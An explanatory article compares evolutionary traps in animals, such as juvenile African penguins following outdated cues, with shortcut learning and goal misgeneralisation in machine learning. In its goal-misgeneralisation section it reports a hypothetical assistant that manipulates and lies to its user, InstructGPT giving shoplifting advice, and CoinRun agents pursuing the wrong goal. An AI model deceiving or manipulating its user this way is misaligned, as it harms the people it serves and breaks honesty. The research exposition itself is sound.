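# Learned cues that stop tracking their goal when the environment changes

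## What happens when a learned cue loses its link to the goal?

Animals and trained computer systems both choose actions using cues, which are observable features of a situation that accompanied good results in the past. They need cues because they usually can't observe the result when they choose. A bird, for example, picks a nest site before it can know how many chicks will live. Cues work as long as the environment stays the same. If it changes so that a cue remains but the good result no longer follows, a learner may keep acting on the cue, sometimes with great skill, and harm itself or its users. Ecologists have described such cases in wild animals since the 1970s, and the same failure occurs in artificial intelligence.

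### The African penguin

Young African penguins leave the nest without their parents and have to find their first feeding grounds on their own. For *Metapopulation Tracking Juvenile Penguins Reveals an Ecosystem-wide Ecological Trap* (2017), Sherley, Ludynia and colleagues fitted satellite transmitters to 54 of them between 2011 and 2013, at eight colonies in Namibia and South Africa that held about 87% of the world's population. The birds swam west or north to water with a surface temperature of roughly 14.5 to 17.5°C and a high concentration of chlorophyll, around 11 milligrams per cubic metre. Chlorophyll indicates phytoplankton, the microscopic plants at the base of the marine food web. Tiny drifting animals eat the phytoplankton, and sardines and anchovies gather to eat those animals, so cold water rich in chlorophyll used to indicate fish. The penguins may well find this water by smell,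 since grazed phytoplankton gives off dimethyl sulfide, a gas that attracts them.

The water is still cold and green, but most of the fish are gone. Overfishing off Namibia removed the sardines, and jellyfish and low-energy gobies replaced them. Off South Africa, local overfishing in the 1950s reduced the number of adult sardines, and from the mid-1990s fishing and changes in temperature and salinity shifted the spawning shoals eastward. The cue still leads the South African penguins to food for their first few weeks at sea. From May to July, they fed where young anchovies were plentiful. The young fish then moved south to spawn around Cape Agulhas, while the penguins went north to where adult sardines once gathered in spring. From August on, the penguins' feeding sites were more likely than chance to have no adult anchovies at all.

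Currents did not carry the birds there. They swam at an average of 57 centimetres a second, while the water moved at 15, and their direction did not correlate with the current's. Only the juveniles from the Eastern Cape colonies ended up among dense shoals of adult fish, apparently because of their different starting place rather than a better rule.

The case has five parts, and the same five recur in every other case of this failure.

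| Part | Meaning | In the penguin case |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | A feature of the situation that a learner uses to choose an action | Cold, chlorophyll-rich water |
| Action | What the learner does on meeting the cue | Swim there and forage |
| Intended goal | What natural selection, a designer or a training signal favoured while the learner was acquiring the cue | Eating enough to survive and breed |
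| Link | The statistical connection between cue and goal in a given environment | Plankton-rich water held sardines and anchovies |
| Change | Whatever breaks the link | Fishing and a changing climate removed or moved the fish and left the plankton |

"Intended" is a loose word here, since natural selection has no intentions. "Learned" describes the lineage, which natural selection adjusted to the cue over many generations. Each penguin follows the cue by instinct, according to the researchers' article in The Conversation, *Young African penguins are dying because they can't find the fish*. Fourteen of the tracked birds had spent part of their early life in human care, and they went to the same places as the rest. Adults are unlikely teachers, because they feed elsewhere and drive juveniles out of their foraging groups. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) also treat evolution as a learning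 process, using learning theory to describe how genetic changes accumulate in organisms whose lives are shorter than the gaps between environmental changes. Each bird inherits a cue-to-action shortcut, a rule that links the cue to an action with no check on whether the action serves the goal.

To estimate the damage, Sherley and colleagues ran a population model of the Western Cape colonies from 2004 to 2015 with two rates of juvenile survival. One run used 19%, the average that earlier fieldwork had found after 2001, and the other used 50%, the average before 2001. The first run followed the observed decline and ended with 2,531 breeding pairs, while the second ended with 5,026. The population shrank by 21% a year in the first run and 16% in the second, a small difference that compounded over eleven years to a factor of about two ((0.84 / 0.79)¹¹ ≈ 2).

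A decline of 16% a year would still remove about 85% of the birds over the whole period, so the misleading cue accounts for only part of the loss. Much of the rest is starvation among adults. Sherley, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *High adult mortality of African Penguins Spheniscus demersus in South Africa*, estimate that about 62,000 breeding birds at two islands near Cape Town, some 95% of those that bred there in 2004, died from lack of food by 2011. The tracking study found no sign that adults are misled by the cue that misleads juveniles. The factor of two also depends on the assumption that the entire drop in juvenile survival comes from where the juveniles choose to feed. If food shortage would have killed some of them anywhere within reach, the cue reduced the population by less than half.

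### Three conditions

A cue is outdated if it was reliable while the learner was acquiring it, its link to the intended goal has since broken, and the learner still acts on it. The case of the juvenile penguins meets all three conditions. Several other kinds of error look similar but fail to meet one of them.

A gambler who wears a lucky shirt acts on a cue that never predicted winning, so restoring an earlier environment would not help. The penguins' inherited rule once worked, and it would work again if the sardines returned.

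Having no response is also different from having an outdated one. An island bird that meets its first rat has no response to rats and has to gain one, while an insect that flies to a lamp has a response it would be better off without. Ecologists do not always make this distinction. *Evolution of the polycrisis* lists island species that respond naively to introduced predators and insects that fly to artificial lights as examples of one phenomenon.

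An outdated cue produces errors in one direction, so averaging a larger sample does not give the right answer. The tracked penguins from each region went the same way in different years. If they were simply poor navigators, some would have overshot, some would have undershot, and a few would have reached the shoals off Cape Agulhas by chance.

Some harm involves no misreading of a cue. Michael Noonan's university lecture notes, *Applied Evolutionary Ecology Part 1*, give the example of the Cape vulture, which likes high perches and often dies on high-voltage electricity towers. The bird's preference leads it to the towers, so a safer perch could save it. People also poison and shoot Cape vultures, and shooting kills them whatever perches they prefer.

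### Evolutionary traps

Ecologists usually call the animal version an evolutionary trap, a term from Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman's *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (2002). They use it for cases where humans suddenly alter an environment and the cues an organism uses to make a behavioural or life-history decision no longer match the decision's normal outcomes, which lowers the organism's survival or reproduction. An ecological trap is the special case in which the decision is where to live or, for the penguins, where to feed. A trap can drive a population extinct if its numbers fall below a critical size before it adapts.

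The wider term covers decisions about timing, food and mates. In *Applied Evolutionary Ecology Part 2*, Noonan describes how great tits use day length to time their breeding so that the chicks hatch when insects are abundant. Warming has changed when the insects are abundant but not day length, so the timing of hatching no longer matches the chicks' food supply.

A cue can also lose its link to the goal while the old habitat stays as good as it was. Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarised light that its surface reflects. Asphalt reflects the same kind of light, often more strongly, so mayflies lay eggs on roads, where every egg dies. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, distinguish three ways a trap can form: a place becomes more attractive without becoming better, becomes worse without becoming less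 attractive, or becomes both more attractive and worse. Asphalt is an example of the first, and the penguins' feeding grounds are an example of the second. For the third, they cite indigo buntings, small songbirds drawn to woodland edges. When experimenters cut forest patches with extra edge, the edges attracted the buntings and, it seems, the predators that raid their nests.

Examples of ecological traps are more common than proof of them. Robertson and Hutto require evidence that animals prefer the bad option or like it at least as much as the good one, a measure of survival or breeding success in each, and a worse result in the option the animals chose. They found 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap or that others had cited as doing so, and five met this standard. Thirty-seven had no reasonable measure of preference. Eighteen relied on the density of animals, nests or territories,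 but weaker animals may crowd into a poor place because stronger ones keep them out of a good one. The mayfly work, which included controlled choices between surfaces, was among the strongest.

The penguin study was published eleven years after that review, and its evidence is uneven by the review's standard. The fish surveys are good, and so is the evidence that the birds swam with purpose. But the study infers preference by comparing the places where penguins fed with random points in the sea. Robertson and Hutto rejected this method in earlier papers because an animal may use a place heavily without having had a real choice. The survival rates also describe whole colonies, not the 54 tracked birds. The trap is still the most plausible explanation for the tracks, but no one has tested preference directly by giving juvenile penguins a choice between two patches of sea.

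### The machine learning version

Machine learning has the same five parts in a different form. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its weights are adjustable numbers, up to billions of them, that determine which output each input produces. *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (2026) describes a neural network as encoding everything it has learned in a single list of numbers, W ∈ ℝᵈ, where d is the number of weights.

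Training sets those numbers. In its simplest form, training uses examples with known answers. A procedure compares the model's output with the right answer, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this very many times. In reinforcement learning, instead of learning from known answers, the system, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores how well things went. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The resulting rule is the agent's policy, π(action | situation), which gives the probability of each action in each situation. For the penguins, survival and breeding act as the reward, and the inherited response to cold green water is part of the policy.

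After training, developers usually freeze a model's weights and release it, partly because changing the weights is risky. Retraining a language model to improve its mathematics can make its prose and code worse, because all three abilities depend on the same weights. Changing the weights also creates an administrative problem. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside sign-offs, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, those documents no longer describe the model in use.

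A model with fixed weights can still respond to new information in its input. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares a model that has had twenty facts trained into its weights, one after another, with the original model, which receives the relevant fact in its prompt along with the question. A fact in the prompt affects that answer but does not change the weights. The update rate, meaning how much a learner's behaviour changes per unit of new experience, is zero for fixed weights in the sense that experience has no lasting effect on them.

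Distribution shift, a difference between the situations a learner trained on and those it now encounters, is routine in industry. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied models at the German engineering company Bosch that had to handle 25 product configurations over five years. Methods that kept learning from new configurations while retaining what the model had learned about old ones reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary retraining on the new data and a separate model for each configuration.

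Distribution shift is a broader idea than a broken link. Many shifts leave the link intact, as when a photograph taken at dusk still shows the same dog. A link can also break while the inputs look exactly as they did in training. For example, a factory model might learn to stop a machine for repair when a bearing runs hot, because on the old product line heat came before breakdowns. If a new line ran hot by design, but within the familiar temperature range, the model would stop healthy machines, and no one could detect the mistake from the readings alone. The penguins are in a similar position, since the plankton and the temperature are what they should be and only the fish are missing.

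### Measuring the link

The strength of a link can be written as a conditional probability, the reliability of the cue:

r = P(goal met | cue present, action taken)

Juvenile survival rates from the Western Cape give a rough estimate of r before and after the change. If "goal met" means that a bird survives its first year at sea, and nearly all juveniles follow the cue, then r was about 0.50 before 2001 and about 0.19 afterwards. These figures are only proxies, because survival also depends on storms, seals and oil spills. Survival also varied a good deal from year to year in both periods.

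The same formula applies to mayflies. If asphalt makes up a share m of the shiny surfaces where they lay their eggs, and no eggs on asphalt hatch, the reliability of polarised light as a cue falls from r to (1 − m)r, even though the ponds have not changed. Asphalt that polarises light more strongly than water attracts more mayflies, which makes m larger than the road's share of the landscape.

When r falls, the action becomes a mistake only if the learner has a better option. If the survival rate were 0.19 in every stretch of sea within reach, swimming to cold green water would not lower a penguin's chance of survival, and the problem would be famine. Robertson and Chalfoun (2016), in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, therefore stress that trapped animals can prefer the most dangerous option when better ones are available. The modelled alternative for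 the penguins was a survival rate of 0.50, so following the cue led to an estimated 31 extra deaths per hundred juveniles. But the 0.50 is the old survival rate carried forward, and nobody measured it in birds that avoided the trap.

A cue's reliability, r, is a property of the environment and can change independently of how strongly the learner responds to the cue, π(action | cue). A cue is outdated when r was high during learning but has since dropped below what some available alternative would give, while π(action | cue) has stayed high. Among the penguins, π can fall over generations if birds that respond less strongly to the cue leave more descendants. In a model with fixed weights, π stays at its trained value however far r drops, until someone retrains the model or puts something in its input that changes the response.

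## Why does a learner come to rely on the cue instead of the goal?

As long as cold green water reliably held fish, a young penguin would have gone to the same places whether its rule was to find cold green water or to find fish. It would have eaten equally well either way, so natural selection could not have favoured one rule over the other. This is called underdetermination, which means that several rules fit a learner's experience equally well and something other than that experience settles which one the learner acquires.

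### Different rules, same score

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were bigger and always appeared at the top right or bottom left, while the moons always appeared at the top left or bottom right. A network could get every training picture right by using shape, the number of white pixels or location. People find shape the obvious answer, but nothing in the training pictures favoured it, and the network used location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

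Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut if it works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ in some systematic way. Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random from the training collection, where the cue and the goal still go together, so a shortcut passes as easily as the intended rule. In their medical example, a classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

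In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) consider two settings of a model's weights that both perform well on the training data but behave differently after a distribution shift. Which one training reaches depends partly on chance, such as the random values the weights start from, and also on the model's inductive bias, the tendency of its design and training procedure to arrive at some rules rather than others. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons.

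Chance alone can strongly affect which cues a learner relies on. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

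A learner can come to rely on a cue even if the cue and the goal sometimes point to different actions during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that earns between 0 and 1 in each training situation. If the cue and the goal point to different actions in a fraction α of situations, an agent that always follows the cue loses at most α on average. In practice, training stops when the agent's average score is within some margin ε of the best possible, so always following the cue counts as success if α is no larger than ε. For example, if the goal is to reach cheese that is in the corner in all but one of a thousand mazes, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. The theorem shows that training can end with such an agent, but not how often it will.

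### Why the cue tends to win

Inductive bias matters more than chance in explaining why so many learners err towards the cue. Chance makes copies of a model differ from one another, so it does not explain why they share an error.

A bias toward simple cues is the best-tested part of the explanation. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested it with images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to sort these images perfectly. Shuffling the vehicles did not change the networks' answers, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The vehicles were also informative, since a network given only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy.

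In that experiment the digit always predicted the correct label, so ignoring the vehicle caused no errors during training. The same researchers then tested a simple cue that was less accurate than the alternatives. In artificial data, the simple cue needed only one straight dividing line and could classify 95% of examples correctly, while several features that needed more complicated boundaries could each classify all of them. The networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on test data. When the researchers removed that cue, the same networks learned the complicated features from the same number of examples and scored 100%, so a lack of capacity or data does not explain the earlier 5% of errors.

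A learner can also rely on a cue because it is more salient than the intended feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). In one experiment, the intended feature indicated the right class 90% of the time and the cue 85%, but the cue's amplitude in the data was 64 times as large. The networks relied on the cue more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a network relied too heavily on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour indicated the class less reliably. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than animals do, which may help explain why, as Geirhos and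 colleagues describe, classifiers that recognise cows on grass miss a cow on a beach.

Some of this bias can be measured before training starts. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fed images to untrained networks and tested how well a linear readout could recover each object's colour, shape and texture from the networks' internal activity. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these features always occurred together and either one alone gave the answer. The networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. In some layers, training made the less favoured feature harder to recover than before.

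*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar preference in an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

Langosco and colleagues also expect learners to rely more on proxies that occur frequently, because a learner has more chances to connect an event with a reward when the event often comes before it. An agent in the video game CoinRun moves right many times for each coin it touches, and a chess player captures many pieces for each game won. This explanation is plausible, but it has less direct evidence than simplicity or salience because these experiments did not vary frequency on its own.

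### A worked example

The smallest model that shows the effect has two inputs and two weights. Let the target y be +1 when the right action is to approach and −1 when it is to avoid. The cue is x₁ = 3y and the goal feature is x₂ = y. Both predict the target perfectly, and the cue differs only in strength, meaning the size of its numbers. The model's output is

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and it approaches if the output is positive. Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For the squared error ½(y − output)², that means

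change in w₁ = η × (y − output) × x₁

change in w₂ = η × (y − output) × x₂

where η is the step size, here 0.01. Take an example with y = +1, so that x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The output is 0 at first and the error is 1, so w₁ rises by 0.03 and w₂ by 0.01. The output is now 3 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.10, which leaves an error of 0.90. An example with y = −1 gives the same changes, because the error and the inputs both switch sign.

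| Step | Cue weight w₁ | Goal weight w₂ | Output when y = +1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.019 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.195 | 0.065 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| End | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0 |

Every step adds three times as much to w₁ as to w₂, so w₁ = 3w₂ throughout. Training stops when the error is zero, that is, when 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. Substituting gives 9w₂ + w₂ = 1, so w₂ = 0.1 and w₁ = 0.3. The cue then contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the output and the goal feature contributes 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. For strengths s₁ and s₂, the cue's share is

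s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 90%

A feature's effect on the output grows with the square of its strength, because a stronger feature gains weight faster and each unit of weight on it moves the output further.

Now the environment changes and the cue reverses. Approaching is still right, so y = +1 and x₂ = 1, but x₁ = −3. The output is

0.3 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8

and the model avoids what it should approach. The penguins' case is the mirror image. The cue stays at +3 while the goal feature falls to −1, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, and the model approaches what it should avoid.

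A model with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would have fitted the training data just as well and given the right answer after either change. Every other pair of weights on the line 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 would also have fitted the training data. Gradient descent ends at (0.3, 0.1) because that is the point on the line nearest to its starting point of zero. D'Amour and colleagues use the same property to analyze models with more weights than examples, where gradient descent started at zero reaches the perfect fit with the smallest weights. In this example, that fit relies mostly on the cue because a strong cue needs less weight than a weak goal feature to produce the same output.

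### Gradient starvation

The goal feature in the example carries all the information the model needs, and if it were the only input, its weight would rise to 1. With the cue present, its weight stops at 0.1. Each weight's update is multiplied by the remaining error, and the cue removes most of that error before the goal feature has gained much weight. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

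The order of learning can make a model rely more on the cue. If the model trains on the cue alone first, the cue's weight, w₁, reaches 1/3 and the error falls to zero. When the goal feature then appears alongside the cue, its weight stays at zero because there is no error left to correct. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to blocking in animals. An animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a new, equally reliable signal predicts it too.

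Most image classifiers minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error. Cross-entropy penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the right answer. If that probability is p, the update from an example is proportional to 1 − p. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the update shrinks by a factor of 50, for strong and weak features alike. If the model has learned little about a weak feature by then, it will learn the rest very slowly.

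*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves the effect for cross-entropy. In a simplified network with two coupled features, strengthening the dominant one lowers the trained network's response to the other. Similarly, in the worked example, raising the cue's strength from 1 to 3 cuts the goal feature's share from 50% to 10%. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights, but the paper also reports an experiment in which an ordinary small network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the experimenters shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common methods against overfitting did not change this.

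The 2018 paper had already measured the effect in photographs. The experimenters brightened every picture of a dog, darkened every picture of a cat and trained a standard network to tell them apart. The network scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way, but 43.2% on unaltered pictures, which is worse than chance. The training pictures still showed whiskers, ears and body shapes, but the network could classify them by brightness alone, which left no error to train it to use those features.

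### Exceptions, more data and larger models

Real training data usually include some cases where the cue and the goal disagree. Suppose that the cue in the worked example reverses in 1% of training cases. The weights (0, 1) are now the only best fit, so a linear model will stop using the cue if training lasts long enough. It first fits what the cue and the goal feature have in common, which removes about 97% of the squared error. The remaining correction is about 280 times slower. (The two rates are the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products of the features, 9.96 and 0.036.) If a developer stops training when the error looks small, the model will still follow the cue.

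Hermann and colleagues likewise found that linear models rely on an available cue only about as much as they should when the features are imperfectly correlated. Adding a single layer of nonlinear units created a bias towards the cue. They also proved a version of this contrast for simplified two-layer networks. The worked example therefore explains how a cue can come to dominate when no examples in the data contradict it, but not why nonlinear networks keep relying on a cue that some examples contradict.

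Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reach a less favourable result even for linear networks. They treat training data as groups of examples scattered around different centres, and suppose that the cue gives the right answer in the large groups and the wrong one in the small groups. If the centres lie at right angles to one another, the size of the final weight on group k's direction is

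πₖmₖ / (V + πₖmₖ²)

where πₖ is the group's share of the examples, mₖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within groups. Take two groups with 47.5% of the examples each and two with 2.5% each, and set mₖ and V to 1. The large groups get weights of 0.32 and the small ones 0.02. With no scatter at all, V is zero and every group gets a weight of 1. Hermann and colleagues assumed very little scatter in their proof, which may be one reason the two results differ. The papers also study different advantages, since Hermann and colleagues made the cue stronger and Lim and colleagues made it more common.

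Lim and colleagues found matching patterns in ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers. Cues such as the background behind a bird predicted the label less well than the intended features, but they lined up better with the directions that the network learns fastest. This evidence is recent and comes from a small, old design.

D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with Big Transfer, a larger network first trained on a far larger collection of images. Big Transfer classified 55.5% of heavily pixelated photographs correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. But across 30 copies of Big Transfer that differed only in the random choices of their final training, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast. The researchers also built 100 models from BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, to judge how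 similar two sentences are. All 100 matched human judgements about equally well, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

In 2020, scale improved the average result but did not determine which rule a model learned. None of these experiments included models as large as those now in wide use, so they do not show how often such models rely on shortcuts, but they do give a reason to doubt that size alone solves the problem. A thousand times more photographs of cows on grass contain no more information about whether "cow" means the animal or the grass. A larger collection helps if it also includes cows on beaches.

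### When the shortcut is the better rule

A learner sometimes relies on a shortcut cue because the cue improves its accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things about the patients that the photographs did not show. If so, the most accurate classifier for those photographs has to use the ink, and this becomes a problem only when someone uses the classifier on patients whom no doctor has examined yet.

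*Gradient Starvation* points out that ignoring weaker features can also help if the dominant feature stays reliable, because it keeps the network from fitting accidental patterns in the weaker ones.

A learner may also come to rely on a cue because its resources are limited. Langosco and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2010) for the observation that agents with little experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. For example, suppose one of two options succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%. A learner judges by the goal itself but can try each option only once. Only the better option succeeds in 36% of cases, and the two tie in another 48%, where the learner guesses right half the time. It therefore picks the better option 60% of the time, and its expected success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. A learner that skips the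 trials and follows a cue that identifies the better option 90% of the time has an expected success rate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%.

Following the cue works better than judging the options directly as long as the cue identifies the better option at least 60% of the time. That threshold rises with more trials, because they make direct judgement more accurate. But when trials are dangerous or take a lot of time or energy, the learner has a reason to keep using the cue. A young penguin that had to test each stretch of ocean for fish could starve before it had a usable sample.

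## When does a misfiring shortcut count as goal misgeneralisation?

When the link between a cue and a goal breaks, a learner that still follows the cue can fail in two ways. It may stop acting competently, which researchers call a capability failure. Or it may competently pursue a goal its designers did not want, even though its training feedback was correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

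The difference between a habit and a learned goal matters because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call. An assistant with only a habit would book a table, and Alice could cancel it. The assistant they imagine has learned the goal of getting Alice into restaurants, so it brings up the curry she has been missing and falsely claims that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

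The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains goal misgeneralisation as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data, which would also cover many capability failures. Researchers mostly use two narrower definitions, both from 2022, which classify some cases differently.

### Agent or device

Langosco and colleagues informally define goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning as when a policy earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. They make "appears to optimise" precise using a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

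A device description lists what a system does in response to each input, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent description names something the system is trying to achieve, such as "reach the red balloon", and predicts whichever actions achieve it. ("Agent" is narrower here than elsewhere in reinforcement learning, where it means any system that acts.) An observer can describe any behaviour either way, so the test is which description predicts it better:

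1. List the objectives R that the system might have and the devices d that it might be. Give each one a prior probability, η(R) or η(d).
2. Work out how probable the observed path τ would be under each objective and each device.
3. Average those probabilities, weighted by the priors:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over all objectives

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over all devices

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over the paths it takes there. We can then use Bayes' rule to infer which goal it is probably pursuing, since the probability of a goal R given the path is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R). The low-reward condition separates this failure from specification gaming, in which a system scores highly on a badly designed reward.

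Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they generated with simple rules. In the results below, a lower number means a better fit.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes straight to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 99.99% |
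| Wanders at random unless it hits a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Goes straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The second path is goal misgeneralisation and the third is a capability failure, so the test separates them as intended. But the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, and sensible priors over objectives are hard to choose. Langosco and colleagues did not carry it out for their video games, where they judged that an agent was pursuing a goal by watching it play.

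### Able to do one thing, doing another

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralisation that would apply to any learning system. They call a system capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, for instance on a small amount of extra data, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or want anything.

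Their simplest example has only three adjustable numbers. An assistant books flights for Alice by giving each one a score:

score = θ₁ × price + θ₂ × stops + θ₃ × (1 if at night, otherwise 0)

Alice's weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, and dislikes stops most. The assistant sees two past choices, and in both she took the only non-stop flight, which left at night and was not the cheapest. The weights (1, −5, 2) reproduce both choices. In the first, the non-stop flight at price 7 scores 7 + 2 = 9, while the two alternatives score 1 and 3. An assistant with these weights behaves perfectly until it can choose between several non-stop flights, and then it books an expensive one at night. Changing the weights for price and night flights would fix this, so the assistant is capable of pursuing the intended goal, and the case counts as goal misgeneralisation.

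Goal misgeneralisation requires that the training feedback was correct, which can be hard to verify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example. OpenAI had told the people rating answers during training to put helpfulness first, so their ratings may have favoured harmful answers like this one.

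### How the definitions treat a fixed reflex

Orseau and colleagues tested a simulated object that turns whenever it meets a wall. A short table of reactions explained its path better than any of the goals they considered, by a factor of more than ten million, even though the object may appear to want to avoid walls. If a policy like this earned little reward in a new environment, the failure would not count as goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition.

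Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on what else the system can do. Following walls is a task, and the object does it well. But a table whose only input is the cell directly ahead can't be tuned to seek a distant target, so this is a capability failure under their definition too. A large network that can already recognise the target but follows walls would satisfy Shah and colleagues' definition but not Langosco and colleagues'. A system that heads efficiently to the wrong place and could not be tuned to find the right one would satisfy only Langosco and colleagues' definition.

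A system doesn't have to plan ahead to count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's go-playing program, which plays well by choosing a move directly from the position, without searching through future moves. Describing the network as a device would require an enormous list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts its moves. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple.

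The result also depends on the observer's priors. Suppose a system takes 25 steps to the right along a corridor in a maze and stops at the end. There are four possible moves, and at each step the system faces an empty cell and has just moved right. Orseau and colleagues' formula for devices averages over every way of responding to that one situation, and gives

p_dev = 6 / (26 × 27 × 28) = 1/3,276

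Their formula for agents averages over how often an agent might make a mistake. If the observer considers N equally likely goals and only the end of the corridor explains the path, it gives

p_agt = (1/N) × (1/26)

The same steps can favour either description, depending on the number of possible goals. With four possible goals, p_agt is 1/104 and the agent description fits about 31 times better than the device description. If each of the 400 squares in a 20-by-20 grid is a possible goal, p_agt is 1/10,400 and the device description fits about three times better.

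### The first demonstrations

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. They used games from Procgen, which generates a new level for each attempt so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Unless they state otherwise, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

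They then trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. To see how often an agent would touch the coin by accident, they also measured a policy that treated the coin as invisible. Even the agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin missed it somewhat less often than this policy, so they may have been slightly drawn to it.

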